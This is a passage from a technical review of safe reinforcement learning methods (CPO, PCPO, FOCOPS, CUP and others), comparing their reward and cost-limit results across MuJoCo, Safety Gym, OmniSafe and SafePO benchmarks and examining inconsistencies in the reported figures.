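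The published tables list the limits beside the results, as a reviewer had asked in the comments released by NeurIPS (2020). Allowing a tolerance of a few per cent, fixed in advance, is more sensible than disqualifying every method whose mean is above the limit. Strict disqualification would make CPO the winner on HalfCheetah and Swimmer because of differences smaller than the noise.

Staying below the cost limit explains little of CPO's lower reward. On Walker2d, its cost was 95% of the limit. A robot that stayed upright and moved at a steady speed for 1,000 steps with that cost would get a reward of about 1,780. CPO's reward was 1,040, so its robots must often have fallen early.

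The experimental settings also favour FOCOPS. On the speed-limit tasks, its trust region was twice as large as CPO's. For the circle tasks, Zhang and colleagues retuned FOCOPS with an even larger trust region but list no matching change for CPO. The circle runs had 10 million environment steps in batches of 50,000, which allowed only 200 updates, so a method restricted to small updates could easily fall behind. Zhang and colleagues used their own PyTorch version of CPO, based on the original authors' release.

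A robot can meet the cost limit in the circle task and still leave the safe strip. If the limit of 50 applies to the discounted sum, as the pseudocode indicates, the robot can spend about a quarter of its time outside, since a robot that was always outside would have a cost of about 199 at the discount of 0.995.

Zhang and colleagues also tested single policies, which is closer to what a user would deploy. For each method, they took the seed with the highest reward among those within the limit at the end of training, and ran it for ten episodes on new random seeds. FOCOPS earned the most on five of the six speed-limit tasks. But its costs on three tasks were now above the limit:

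| Task | Limit | Cost of the chosen FOCOPS policy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 105.21 ± 5.91 | 2% |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 158.39 ± 6.56 | 4% |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 21.58 ± 0.74 | 7% |

Humanoid is the only task where the cost exceeds the limit by clearly more than the uncertainty. Such excesses are likely when a policy is chosen for high reward and a cost just under the limit, because it may have met the limit by luck. The cost of a chosen policy should be measured again on new episodes before anyone relies on it.

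### The CUP experiments

Yang, Ji and colleagues used five locomotion tasks with ten seeds, rounding the limits slightly, and added PCPO to the comparison.

| Task | Limit | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1,030 / 120.8 | 481 / 131.1 | 1,012 / 112.5 | 91 / 174.8 | 1,663 / 101.3 | 1,744 / 99.1 |
| Hopper | 83 | 876 / 76.6 | 1,025 / 40.4 | 1,010 / 83.3 | 215 / 36.6 | 1,688 / 102.3 | 2,026 / 80.0 |
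| Swimmer | 24.5 | 18.8 / 42.1 | 27.4 / 49.6 | 35.6 / 54.9 | 37.7 / 74.4 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 33.4 / 23.3 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 327 / 26.1 | 308 / 18.2 | 322 / 22.9 | 962 / 48.7 | 543 / 20.0 | 1,067 / 19.9 |
| Humanoid circle | 50 | 238 / 43.6 | 384 / 53.8 | 243 / 41.2 | 525 / 50.8 | 713 / 47.7 | 769 / 48.2 |

CUP met all five limits, while PCPO broke four and CPO broke three. FOCOPS broke Hopper's limit by 23% and Swimmer's by 8%, though the Swimmer excess is within the reported spread. PCPO's results are hard to interpret because the paper gives neither its settings nor the source of its code. In PCPO's own paper, it was the only method that learned to meet every limit.

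The other experiments use Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks in which a simple point robot or a two-wheeled car drives to goals or presses buttons. The cost limit is 25 throughout.

| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 21.3 / 39.0 | 19.2 / 28.2 | 16.2 / 21.8 | 12.5 / 34.7 | 23.7 / 24.7 |
| Point, button | 17.7 / 69.6 | 5.4 / 25.2 | 4.7 / 30.4 | 8.4 / 18.6 | 19.5 / 26.7 |
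| Car, goal | 33.0 / 30.5 | 17.8 / 23.0 | 19.9 / 29.6 | 17.7 / 25.5 | 27.4 / 30.8 |
| Car, button | 5.8 / 93.9 | 0.5 / 23.2 | 0.4 / 16.2 | 9.5 / 19.6 | 12.1 / 29.4 |

Here CUP earned the most reward on three tasks but exceeded the limit on three, by 7%, 23% and 18%. FOCOPS stayed within the limit on both button tasks and earned more reward than any other method that did so.

The paper's discussion of these results doesn't match the table. Yang, Ji and colleagues write that CUP earned a reward of 21.27 within the cost limit on the point robot's button task, but the table lists a reward of 19.52 at a cost of 26.67. They also write that CPO's higher reward on the car's goal task came at a higher cost than CUP's, but CPO's cost was slightly lower (30.50 against 30.81). CPO's reward there is listed as 33.00 ± 0.00, which isn't a credible spread for a learning algorithm. The table's caption lists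 ten seeds, while the learning curves for the same benchmark use three. These figures need rechecking before anyone uses them to choose a method.

Yang, Ji and colleagues also observe that the initial policies of CPO and PCPO can be infeasible on two of these tasks, and suggest that the methods' Taylor approximations cause this. The initial policy exists before the first update, so the approximations can't have affected it.

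### The same methods in both papers

Four methods and five tasks appear in both papers, with nearly identical limits. This table shows each reward in the CUP paper divided by the corresponding reward in the FOCOPS paper.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 1.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Swimmer | 1.20 | 1.29 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
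| Humanoid | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Humanoid circle | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

On Humanoid, the rewards for CPO and FOCOPS are 3,952.7 and 4,529.7 in the FOCOPS paper, but 326.95 and 542.5 in the CUP paper. The costs also differ between the papers, with CPO's cost on Ant 3% below the limit in the FOCOPS paper and 17% above it in the CUP paper.

### A limit in different units

The rewards may explain why CPO broke the limit on Ant. In Ant and Hopper, the reward at each step is forward speed plus at most 1 for staying healthy. If the reported cost were the undiscounted sum of speeds over an episode, the total reward could be at most the cost plus 1,000 in these two tasks, and at most the cost in Swimmer, where only forward speed is rewarded.

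In the CUP paper, FOCOPS and CUP exceed this bound on all three tasks, so their costs must be discounted sums. CPO, PCPO and the two Lagrangian methods never exceed it, as expected if their costs are plain totals. In the FOCOPS paper, all four methods exceed it on Ant.

The rewards near 1,000 also suggest that the limit applied to the plain total rather than the discounted sum. On Ant, CPO earned 1,030 and PPO-Lagrangian 1,012, about what a robot would earn for standing still without falling. A limit of 103 on the plain total allows only about a tenth of the speed that it allows on the discounted sum, so standing almost still would be the right response.

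The mismatch probably comes from the code. Yang, Ji and colleagues took CPO and the Lagrangian methods from OpenAI's Safety-starter-agents, which accompanies Safety Gym, where limits apply to the undiscounted total cost. For FOCOPS they used the official code, and the published FOCOPS pseudocode discounts the cost. If this explanation is right, CPO's violations on Ant and Swimmer are artefacts of the mismatch. At a steady speed, its costs of 121 and 42 correspond to discounted sums of about 12 and 4, far below the limits of 103 and 24.5. All twelve results fit this explanation, but the evidence is indirect because a robot that moves sideways or falls early could also stay under the bound.

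### Humanoids that fall

A stricter speed limit can't explain the Humanoid results. The robot earns a reward of 5 for every step it stays upright, so it would score close to 5,000 by standing still for a whole episode. Dividing a score by 5 gives a rough estimate of how many steps the robot stayed up. In the FOCOPS paper, the robot lasted about 900 steps with FOCOPS and 790 with CPO. In the CUP paper, it lasted about 110 steps with FOCOPS, 65 with CPO and 210 with CUP. The robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian in the FOCOPS paper, which scored 471, also soon fell.

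Falling also lowers the measured cost, because an episode that ends after 110 steps has only about two-thirds of the total discount weight of a full one. A robot that falls at that point can therefore move about 50% faster than one that completes the episode and have the same cost. This means FOCOPS's cost of 20.0 in the CUP paper is not comparable with the 18.6 in the FOCOPS paper.

The published settings don't explain why FOCOPS did so much worse. The CUP paper lists the same learning rates, network size, temperature and trust region for FOCOPS as the FOCOPS paper does. It uses larger batches (5,000 steps instead of 2,048) and weaker regularisation for the critics, but neither change would obviously stop a robot from learning to stand. Too little training could, but the text of the FOCOPS paper doesn't give the training length for its main speed-limit runs. The CUP averages cover 2.5 million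 steps, and if that was the whole run, they include the early period when every robot falls.

The settings differ more for Humanoid circle. The CUP paper gives a single list of settings, with batches a tenth the size, a lower discount factor, and FOCOPS's values for the speed-limit tasks instead of those retuned for the circle tasks. Shorter training or unsuitable settings could explain the lower scores of all four shared methods.

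### How the disagreement affects the rankings

FOCOPS's advantage over CPO is fairly well supported in its own paper, where both methods faced the same discounted limits. The CUP paper adds little support, because the two methods probably had different limits on Ant, Hopper and Swimmer, and neither learned to stay upright for long on Humanoid. The same mismatch undermines CUP's lead over CPO. In *CUP*, an earlier version of the paper, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) partly attributed CUP's good performance to tighter theoretical bounds. A looser speed limit is a simpler explanation for the gap with CPO on these tasks.

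CUP and FOCOPS seem to have had limits in the same units, so their comparison is fairer. But CUP's lead depends on the FOCOPS scores in the CUP paper, which are lower than those in the FOCOPS paper. Against the FOCOPS paper's scores, CUP is ahead by about 4% on Hopper and Swimmer, within the reported spread, and behind by 5% on Ant, 31% on Humanoid circle and 76% on Humanoid. Scores from different papers can't establish that FOCOPS is better, but they show that the FOCOPS baseline in the CUP paper was far from its best on the humanoid robots.

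Rerunning the official code, *Implementation for First Order Constraint Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS)*, could settle the largest discrepancy. Its example is the Humanoid speed-limit task with default settings, which can be started with a single command. Logging the episode length and both the discounted and undiscounted cost would show whether the robot stays upright and which limit it meets.

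## Independent benchmarks and later comparisons

In tests by other teams, neither FOCOPS nor CUP has a clear lead over CPO. On speed-limit tasks, all four methods usually satisfy the constraint, and CPO, FOCOPS and CUP earn similar rewards. On navigation tasks, all four often violate the constraint, and their ranking changes with the robot and the library.

The two largest comparisons are the Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe benchmarks. Ji and colleagues published Safety-Gymnasium with the SafePO library and tested CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP on 20 navigation tasks and six speed-limit tasks. OmniSafe's benchmark covers eight navigation tasks and the same six speed-limit tasks. Both benchmarks are independent of CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS but not of CUP, because Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai and Yaodong Yang worked on CUP and both benchmarks. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses the four methods as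 baselines for a new method and sets the cost limit to zero.

The table counts the tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit.

| Comparison | Limit | Tasks | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, speed | 25 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| OmniSafe, speed | 25 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Ji and colleagues, navigation | 25 | 20 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| OmniSafe, navigation | 25 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
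| Wagner and colleagues, mixed | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two benchmarks with a limit of 25 should not count as separate confirmations. CPO's reward as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's differs by at most 0.01 between them on Ant, Hopper and Humanoid, so the libraries may share code. The PCPO results need particular caution because OmniSafe's version has the error in the reward step. SafePO's PCPO gets the same fraction on Ant (0.38), so its code should be checked too.

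### Speed limits

OmniSafe trained each method for 10 million steps, and its script lists five seeds. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

| Task | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099 / 14.1 | 2,257 / 10.4 | 3,184 / 14.8 | 3,216 / 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,786 / 4.7 | 1,678 / 19.1 | 2,965 / 2.4 | 2,851 / 4.3 |
| Hopper | 1,714 / 13.4 | 1,551 / 15.5 | 1,438 / 10.1 | 1,716 / 7.5 |
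| Humanoid | 6,465 / 0.2 | 5,852 / 0.2 | 6,489 / 13.9 | 6,110 / 24.7 |
| Swimmer | 65.3 / 18.2 | 54.4 / 17.3 | 53.9 / 29.8 | 63.8 / 22.0 |
| Walker2d | 2,075 / 21.9 | 1,803 / 18.8 | 3,117 / 8.8 | 2,467 / 6.6 |

In its own paper, FOCOPS earned between 10% and 147% more reward than CPO. In OmniSafe's benchmark, the difference ranges from 18% less on Swimmer to 50% more on Walker2d, and it is below 7% on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Larger batches may have helped CPO, because it takes only one policy step per batch and a noisy gradient can spoil the whole update. OmniSafe collected 20,000 environment steps per update, about ten times as many as Zhang and colleagues did for their speed-limit tasks.

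The tasks also limit how far one method can outscore another. In HalfCheetah, the reward at each step is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) gives the speed threshold as 3.2096 metres per second. A robot running at that threshold for 1,000 steps would earn about 3,210 before the penalty. CPO reached 87% of that, CUP 89% and FOCOPS 92%.

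The methods differ more clearly on Walker2d. With a threshold of 2.34 and a reward of 1 for each step upright, the same calculation gives about 3,340. FOCOPS reached 93% of that, CUP 74% and CPO 62%. CPO's results had a standard deviation of 962, against 54 for FOCOPS, so some of them were good despite the low average.

In Ji and colleagues' table, FOCOPS exceeds the cost limit on Swimmer by 30%, although they write that every safe method kept its average cost within the limit on the speed tasks. OmniSafe's FOCOPS exceeded the same limit by 19%, and the version that *CSPO* used as a baseline exceeded it by 21%. The library implementations may be causing these overruns. When Ji and colleagues ran the original FOCOPS code on Swimmer, it earned more reward than SafePO's version, and its cost was 29% below the limit.

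### Navigation

The next table gives OmniSafe's results for the goal and button tasks, again at a limit of 25, with the reward of unconstrained PPO for comparison. The numbers 1 and 2 are difficulty levels, and level 2 has more hazards.

| Task | PPO reward | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal 1 | 25.4 | 20.5 / 28.8 | 18.6 / 23.0 | 15.0 / 33.7 | 14.4 / 19.0 |
| Point, goal 2 | 25.5 | 2.5 / 40.8 | 1.1 / 51.9 | 2.2 / 37.9 | 1.1 / 107.3 |
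| Point, button 1 | 27.0 | 4.0 / 40.0 | 2.7 / 49.4 | 5.9 / 38.2 | 3.5 / 39.6 |
| Point, button 2 | 25.9 | 5.1 / 48.9 | 1.1 / 41.1 | 2.4 / 17.9 | 2.9 / 54.2 |
| Car, goal 1 | 33.4 | 25.5 / 43.3 | 21.6 / 38.4 | 15.2 / 31.7 | 6.1 / 36.1 |
| Car, goal 2 | 29.9 | 3.6 / 32.7 | 1.6 / 48.1 | 2.1 / 31.6 | 1.8 / 95.4 |
| Car, button 1 | 17.5 | 0.8 / 37.9 | 0.4 / 40.5 | 0.2 / 31.8 | 1.5 / 103.2 |
| Car, button 2 | 21.4 | 0.2 / 48.6 | 0.7 / 49.7 | 1.1 / 46.8 | 1.5 / 173.7 |

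On every task except the two easier goal tasks, none of the four methods earned more than 22% of PPO's reward, and nearly all still exceeded the cost limit. CUP had the highest costs, at up to seven times the limit.

The larger set of 20 tasks from Ji and colleagues adds a racing car and two four-legged robots, Ant and Doggo. In this summary, costs are multiples of the cost limit and rewards are fractions of PPO's reward.

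| Over 20 navigation tasks | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within the limit | 8 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Within the limit and at least a quarter of PPO's reward | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Average cost | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Highest cost on any task | 4.01 | 2.87 | 4.49 | 5.50 |
| Average reward | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

CUP stays within the cost limit most often, but when it exceeds the limit, it can do so by a wide margin. CPO earns the most reward and has a lower average cost than FOCOPS or CUP. Counting the tasks within the limit overstates how well every method works, since a robot that hardly moves rarely hits anything. On Doggo's button task, for example, CPO's cost was 0.15 times the limit and its reward was 0.00.

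FOCOPS has the lowest average cost in OmniSafe's navigation results but the highest in SafePO's, mostly because of the choice of robots. On the eight SafePO tasks with the point robot or the car, FOCOPS had an average cost of 1.23 times the limit, compared with 1.61 for CPO. On the four tasks with Doggo, a legged robot, FOCOPS exceeded the limit every time and averaged 3.21 times the limit, compared with 0.47 for CPO. Results from wheeled robots are therefore weak evidence of how these methods will perform on legged ones.

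Ji and colleagues attribute the wider differences on navigation tasks to randomness. Goals move to random places during an episode, so its cost depends partly on luck. A batch of 20,000 steps contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 50, the batch average has a standard error of 11, nearly half the cost limit.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that the critic consistently underestimated cost, both in CPO and in a Lagrangian method with a more elaborate rule for the multiplier. They compared the critic's estimates with the true values, measured by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes. They argue that because the policy favours actions with low estimated cost, it tends to choose those whose cost the critic underestimates.

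If the cost critic underestimates all states equally, the error does little harm because it almost cancels in the cost advantage. It does more harm when it is larger in dangerous states. For example, if the critic is right about the current state but estimates 5 too little for the next one, then at γ = 0.99 the action's estimated cost advantage is 4.95 too low. Gao and colleagues propose storing unsafe states in a memory and adding an artificial cost to states that resemble them. PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP also rely on cost critics, so the same error could affect them, but the comparison of estimated and true costs did not include them.

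### PCPO compared with CPO

PCPO earns less reward than CPO on 13 of OmniSafe's 14 tasks. OmniSafe's *Case Study* calls PCPO conservative, meaning that it accepts lower reward for lower cost. However, PCPO's average cost on the navigation tasks is lower than CPO's in SafePO but higher in OmniSafe (42.8 against 40.1).

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares CPO and PCPO in a separate codebase, but its comparison does not include FOCOPS or CUP. The benchmark has 72 combinations of robots, tasks and hazards, and the robots include a drone and two arms. CPO and PCPO used the same network, training procedure and trust region. The target cost was zero, and neither method reached it.

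On the goal task, projection made PCPO much safer than CPO with the drone but lowered its reward. With other robots, PCPO was often slightly less safe than CPO, and with the six-jointed arm it earned less reward without being any safer. CPO kept its reward close to unconstrained TRPO's but had more trouble with safety on complex robots. These results agree poorly with the PCPO paper, where PCPO beat CPO on both reward and cost.

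### A cost limit of zero

A cost limit of 25 allows some collisions. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and ran five seeds for 20 million steps each, using SafePO's code for the older methods. All the navigation tasks were at level 2. Each table cell again shows reward, then cost.

| Task | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, push a box | −1.6 / 5.8 | −1.4 / 14 | −0.3 / 35 | 0.2 / 25 | 0.4 / 8 |
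| Car, push a box | −1.4 / 4.2 | −0.6 / 17 | 0.1 / 35 | 0.0 / 85 | 0.5 / 14 |
| Point, goal | −1.5 / 9.3 | −1.6 / 18 | 6.5 / 88 | 7.2 / 110 | 2.4 / 18 |
| Car, goal | −0.9 / 13 | −1.0 / 17 | 6.0 / 86 | 6.1 / 110 | 2.1 / 18 |
| Car, circle | 1.0 / 1.0 | 12 / 4.4 | 8.4 / 3.9 | 9.6 / 48 | 7.5 / 0.3 |
| Hopper, speed | 880 / 0 | 750 / 3.9 | 970 / 0.1 | 1,400 / 0.4 | 860 / 0.0 |
| Swimmer, speed | −3.8 / 0.0 | −8.2 / 73 | 20 / 3.0 | 38 / 0.1 | 49 / 0.9 |

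Of the four older methods, CPO has the lowest cost on all seven tasks, but its reward is negative on five of them. FOCOPS and CUP earn much more reward on the two goal tasks, with costs of 86 to 110. CUP completes only 15% of its goal episodes without a violation, compared with more than 80% for CPO.

Wagner and colleagues trace CPO's low reward to its recovery step, which ignores reward. When the cost limit is zero, almost any cost can trigger this step. In their example, the agent earns a reward for moving to a second state, where one of two actions incurs a cost. The best policy moves there and picks the safe action. As long as CPO's policy has some chance of picking the unsafe action, moving there adds expected cost, so CPO never raises the probability of moving. If the agent starts with a 10% chance of moving, its reward never exceeds a tenth of the best possible.

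Each SB-TRPO update must achieve a fixed share (75% in the main tests) of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and it uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. A share of 100% would give CPO's update. C-TRPO's trust region contains only safe policies in theory, but the method still has CPO's recovery step, and its reward was negative on the same five tasks. In the *CSPO* experiments, with a cost limit of 25, C-TRPO stayed within the limit on six of nine tasks.

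The older methods may have been at a disadvantage in the SB-TRPO tests. Wagner and colleagues used SafePO's default settings for them but chose SB-TRPO's required share after a search. SB-TRPO also ran 50 conjugate gradient iterations with damping of 0.02, while CPO and PCPO ran 15 with damping of 0.1. For FOCOPS and CUP, the settings list a value of 2 for ν, presumably the cap. The cost limit is zero and the cost can't fall below it, so ν can only rise to the cap and stay there. The high costs on the goal tasks may partly reflect a cap that is too low.

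### How long violations last

*CSPO* also measures how long violations last during training, counting the epochs (20,000 robot steps each) from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit. It gives results for FOCOPS and CUP, but not for CPO or PCPO.

| Task | FOCOPS | CUP | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 21.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Point, button | 9.5 | 12.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
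| Car, goal | 39.5 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Car, button | 11.4 | 10.4 | 11.8 | 4.5 |
| Ant | 24.0 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 8.1 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 35.7 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 8.2 |
| Hopper | 14.1 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| Swimmer | 77.5 | 38.5 | 8.7 | 4.4 |

FOCOPS's recovery time of 21.5 epochs on the point robot's goal task amounts to 430,000 steps, or about 2.4 hours on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. Some of these averages are very uncertain. For example, the FOCOPS average on Swimmer has a standard deviation of 76. Part of the slow recovery may also come from tuning, because FOCOPS and CUP updated ν with a learning rate of 0.01, while PPO-Lagrangian and CSPO used 0.035.

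Ji and colleagues found that CPO's cost varied less around the limit than PPO-Lagrangian's. In OmniSafe's navigation results, the standard deviation of cost averages 16 for CPO and 25 for PCPO, but 60 for FOCOPS and 107 for CUP. The second-order methods therefore exceeded the limit by more predictable amounts, which is useful because a user can correct a steady excess by training with a lower limit.

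OmniSafe's *Case Study* is more favourable to CUP and credits its projection with keeping the distribution of violations below the limit. It plots the cost of every training episode on four tasks, except outliers beyond three standard deviations. This removes the worst violations, which matter most for a physical robot. In OmniSafe's own benchmark table, CUP ends above the limit on seven of the eight navigation tasks.

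### The same method in different code

A baseline's score depends heavily on its implementation. Ji and colleagues ran CPO from three libraries on the Humanoid speed task. CPO earned 0.71 of PPO's reward in SafePO, 0.36 in RL-Safety-Algorithms and 0.05 in Safety-starter-agents. Both Lagrangian methods also did badly in Safety-starter-agents, with 0.05 and 0.07.

This helps explain the CUP paper's low Humanoid scores for CPO and the Lagrangian methods, which came from that library, but not its low score for FOCOPS, which came from the official code. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the original FOCOPS code earned 0.73 of PPO's reward on Humanoid and stayed well within the limit. That test used a different speed limit, but the result suggests that the CUP paper's low FOCOPS score came from a problem with its runs.

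On navigation tasks, the two versions of FOCOPS behave almost like different methods:

| Task | SafePO: reward | SafePO: cost | Original code: reward | Original code: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, button | 0.04 | 1.21 | 0.53 | 6.02 |
| Car, goal | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 2.45 |
| Point, button | 0.25 | 1.53 | 0.70 | 3.74 |
| Point, goal | 0.56 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 1.53 |

(Rewards are fractions of PPO's, and costs are multiples of the limit.)

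The original FOCOPS code gets more reward than SafePO's version on every task, but it also exceeds every limit. Ji and colleagues do not explain the difference. A paper could therefore call FOCOPS unsafe if it used the original code as its baseline, or too conservative on the button tasks if it used SafePO's.

Results for the same baseline can differ even within one library. The *CSPO* experiments used OmniSafe's code, with the same limit and number of steps as OmniSafe's benchmark. On Humanoid, FOCOPS had a reward of 5,296 at a cost of 26.7 in the CSPO experiments, compared with 6,489 at 13.9 in the benchmark. On the point robot's button task, CPO did better than in the benchmark, with a reward of 7.0 at a cost of 25.0 instead of 4.0 at 40.0. So the CSPO experiments did not put every baseline at a disadvantage, but small differences in reward between methods mean little.

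CSPO stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks. On all four navigation tasks, it earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limit. Its margin over CPO was sometimes small. On the point robot's goal task, CSPO earned a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while CPO earned 22.6 at a cost of 26.9. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS earned 2,871 within the limit, 43% more than CSPO. The CSPO experiments used different correction strengths for locomotion and navigation, so the results reflect some tuning by task type.

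### From simulation to robots

All of these comparisons took place in simulation. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to complex real-world applications, and they leave transfer to physical robots for future work. Zhao and colleagues are still adding more realistic robot models to GUARD. Its drone and arms are closer to industrial machines than Swimmer or Hopper, but only CPO and PCPO have results on them.

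Physical robots also wear out and break, while the simulated robots in these benchmarks stay the same throughout training. Coursey and colleagues removed a leg from HalfCheetah for a million steps at a time and then restored it, with a speed limit throughout. In this and two similar benchmarks, existing methods generally could not both stay within their safety limits and retain the ability to control the robot in its earlier condition. A policy that met its cost limit before the damage may therefore need to be checked again after a repair as well.
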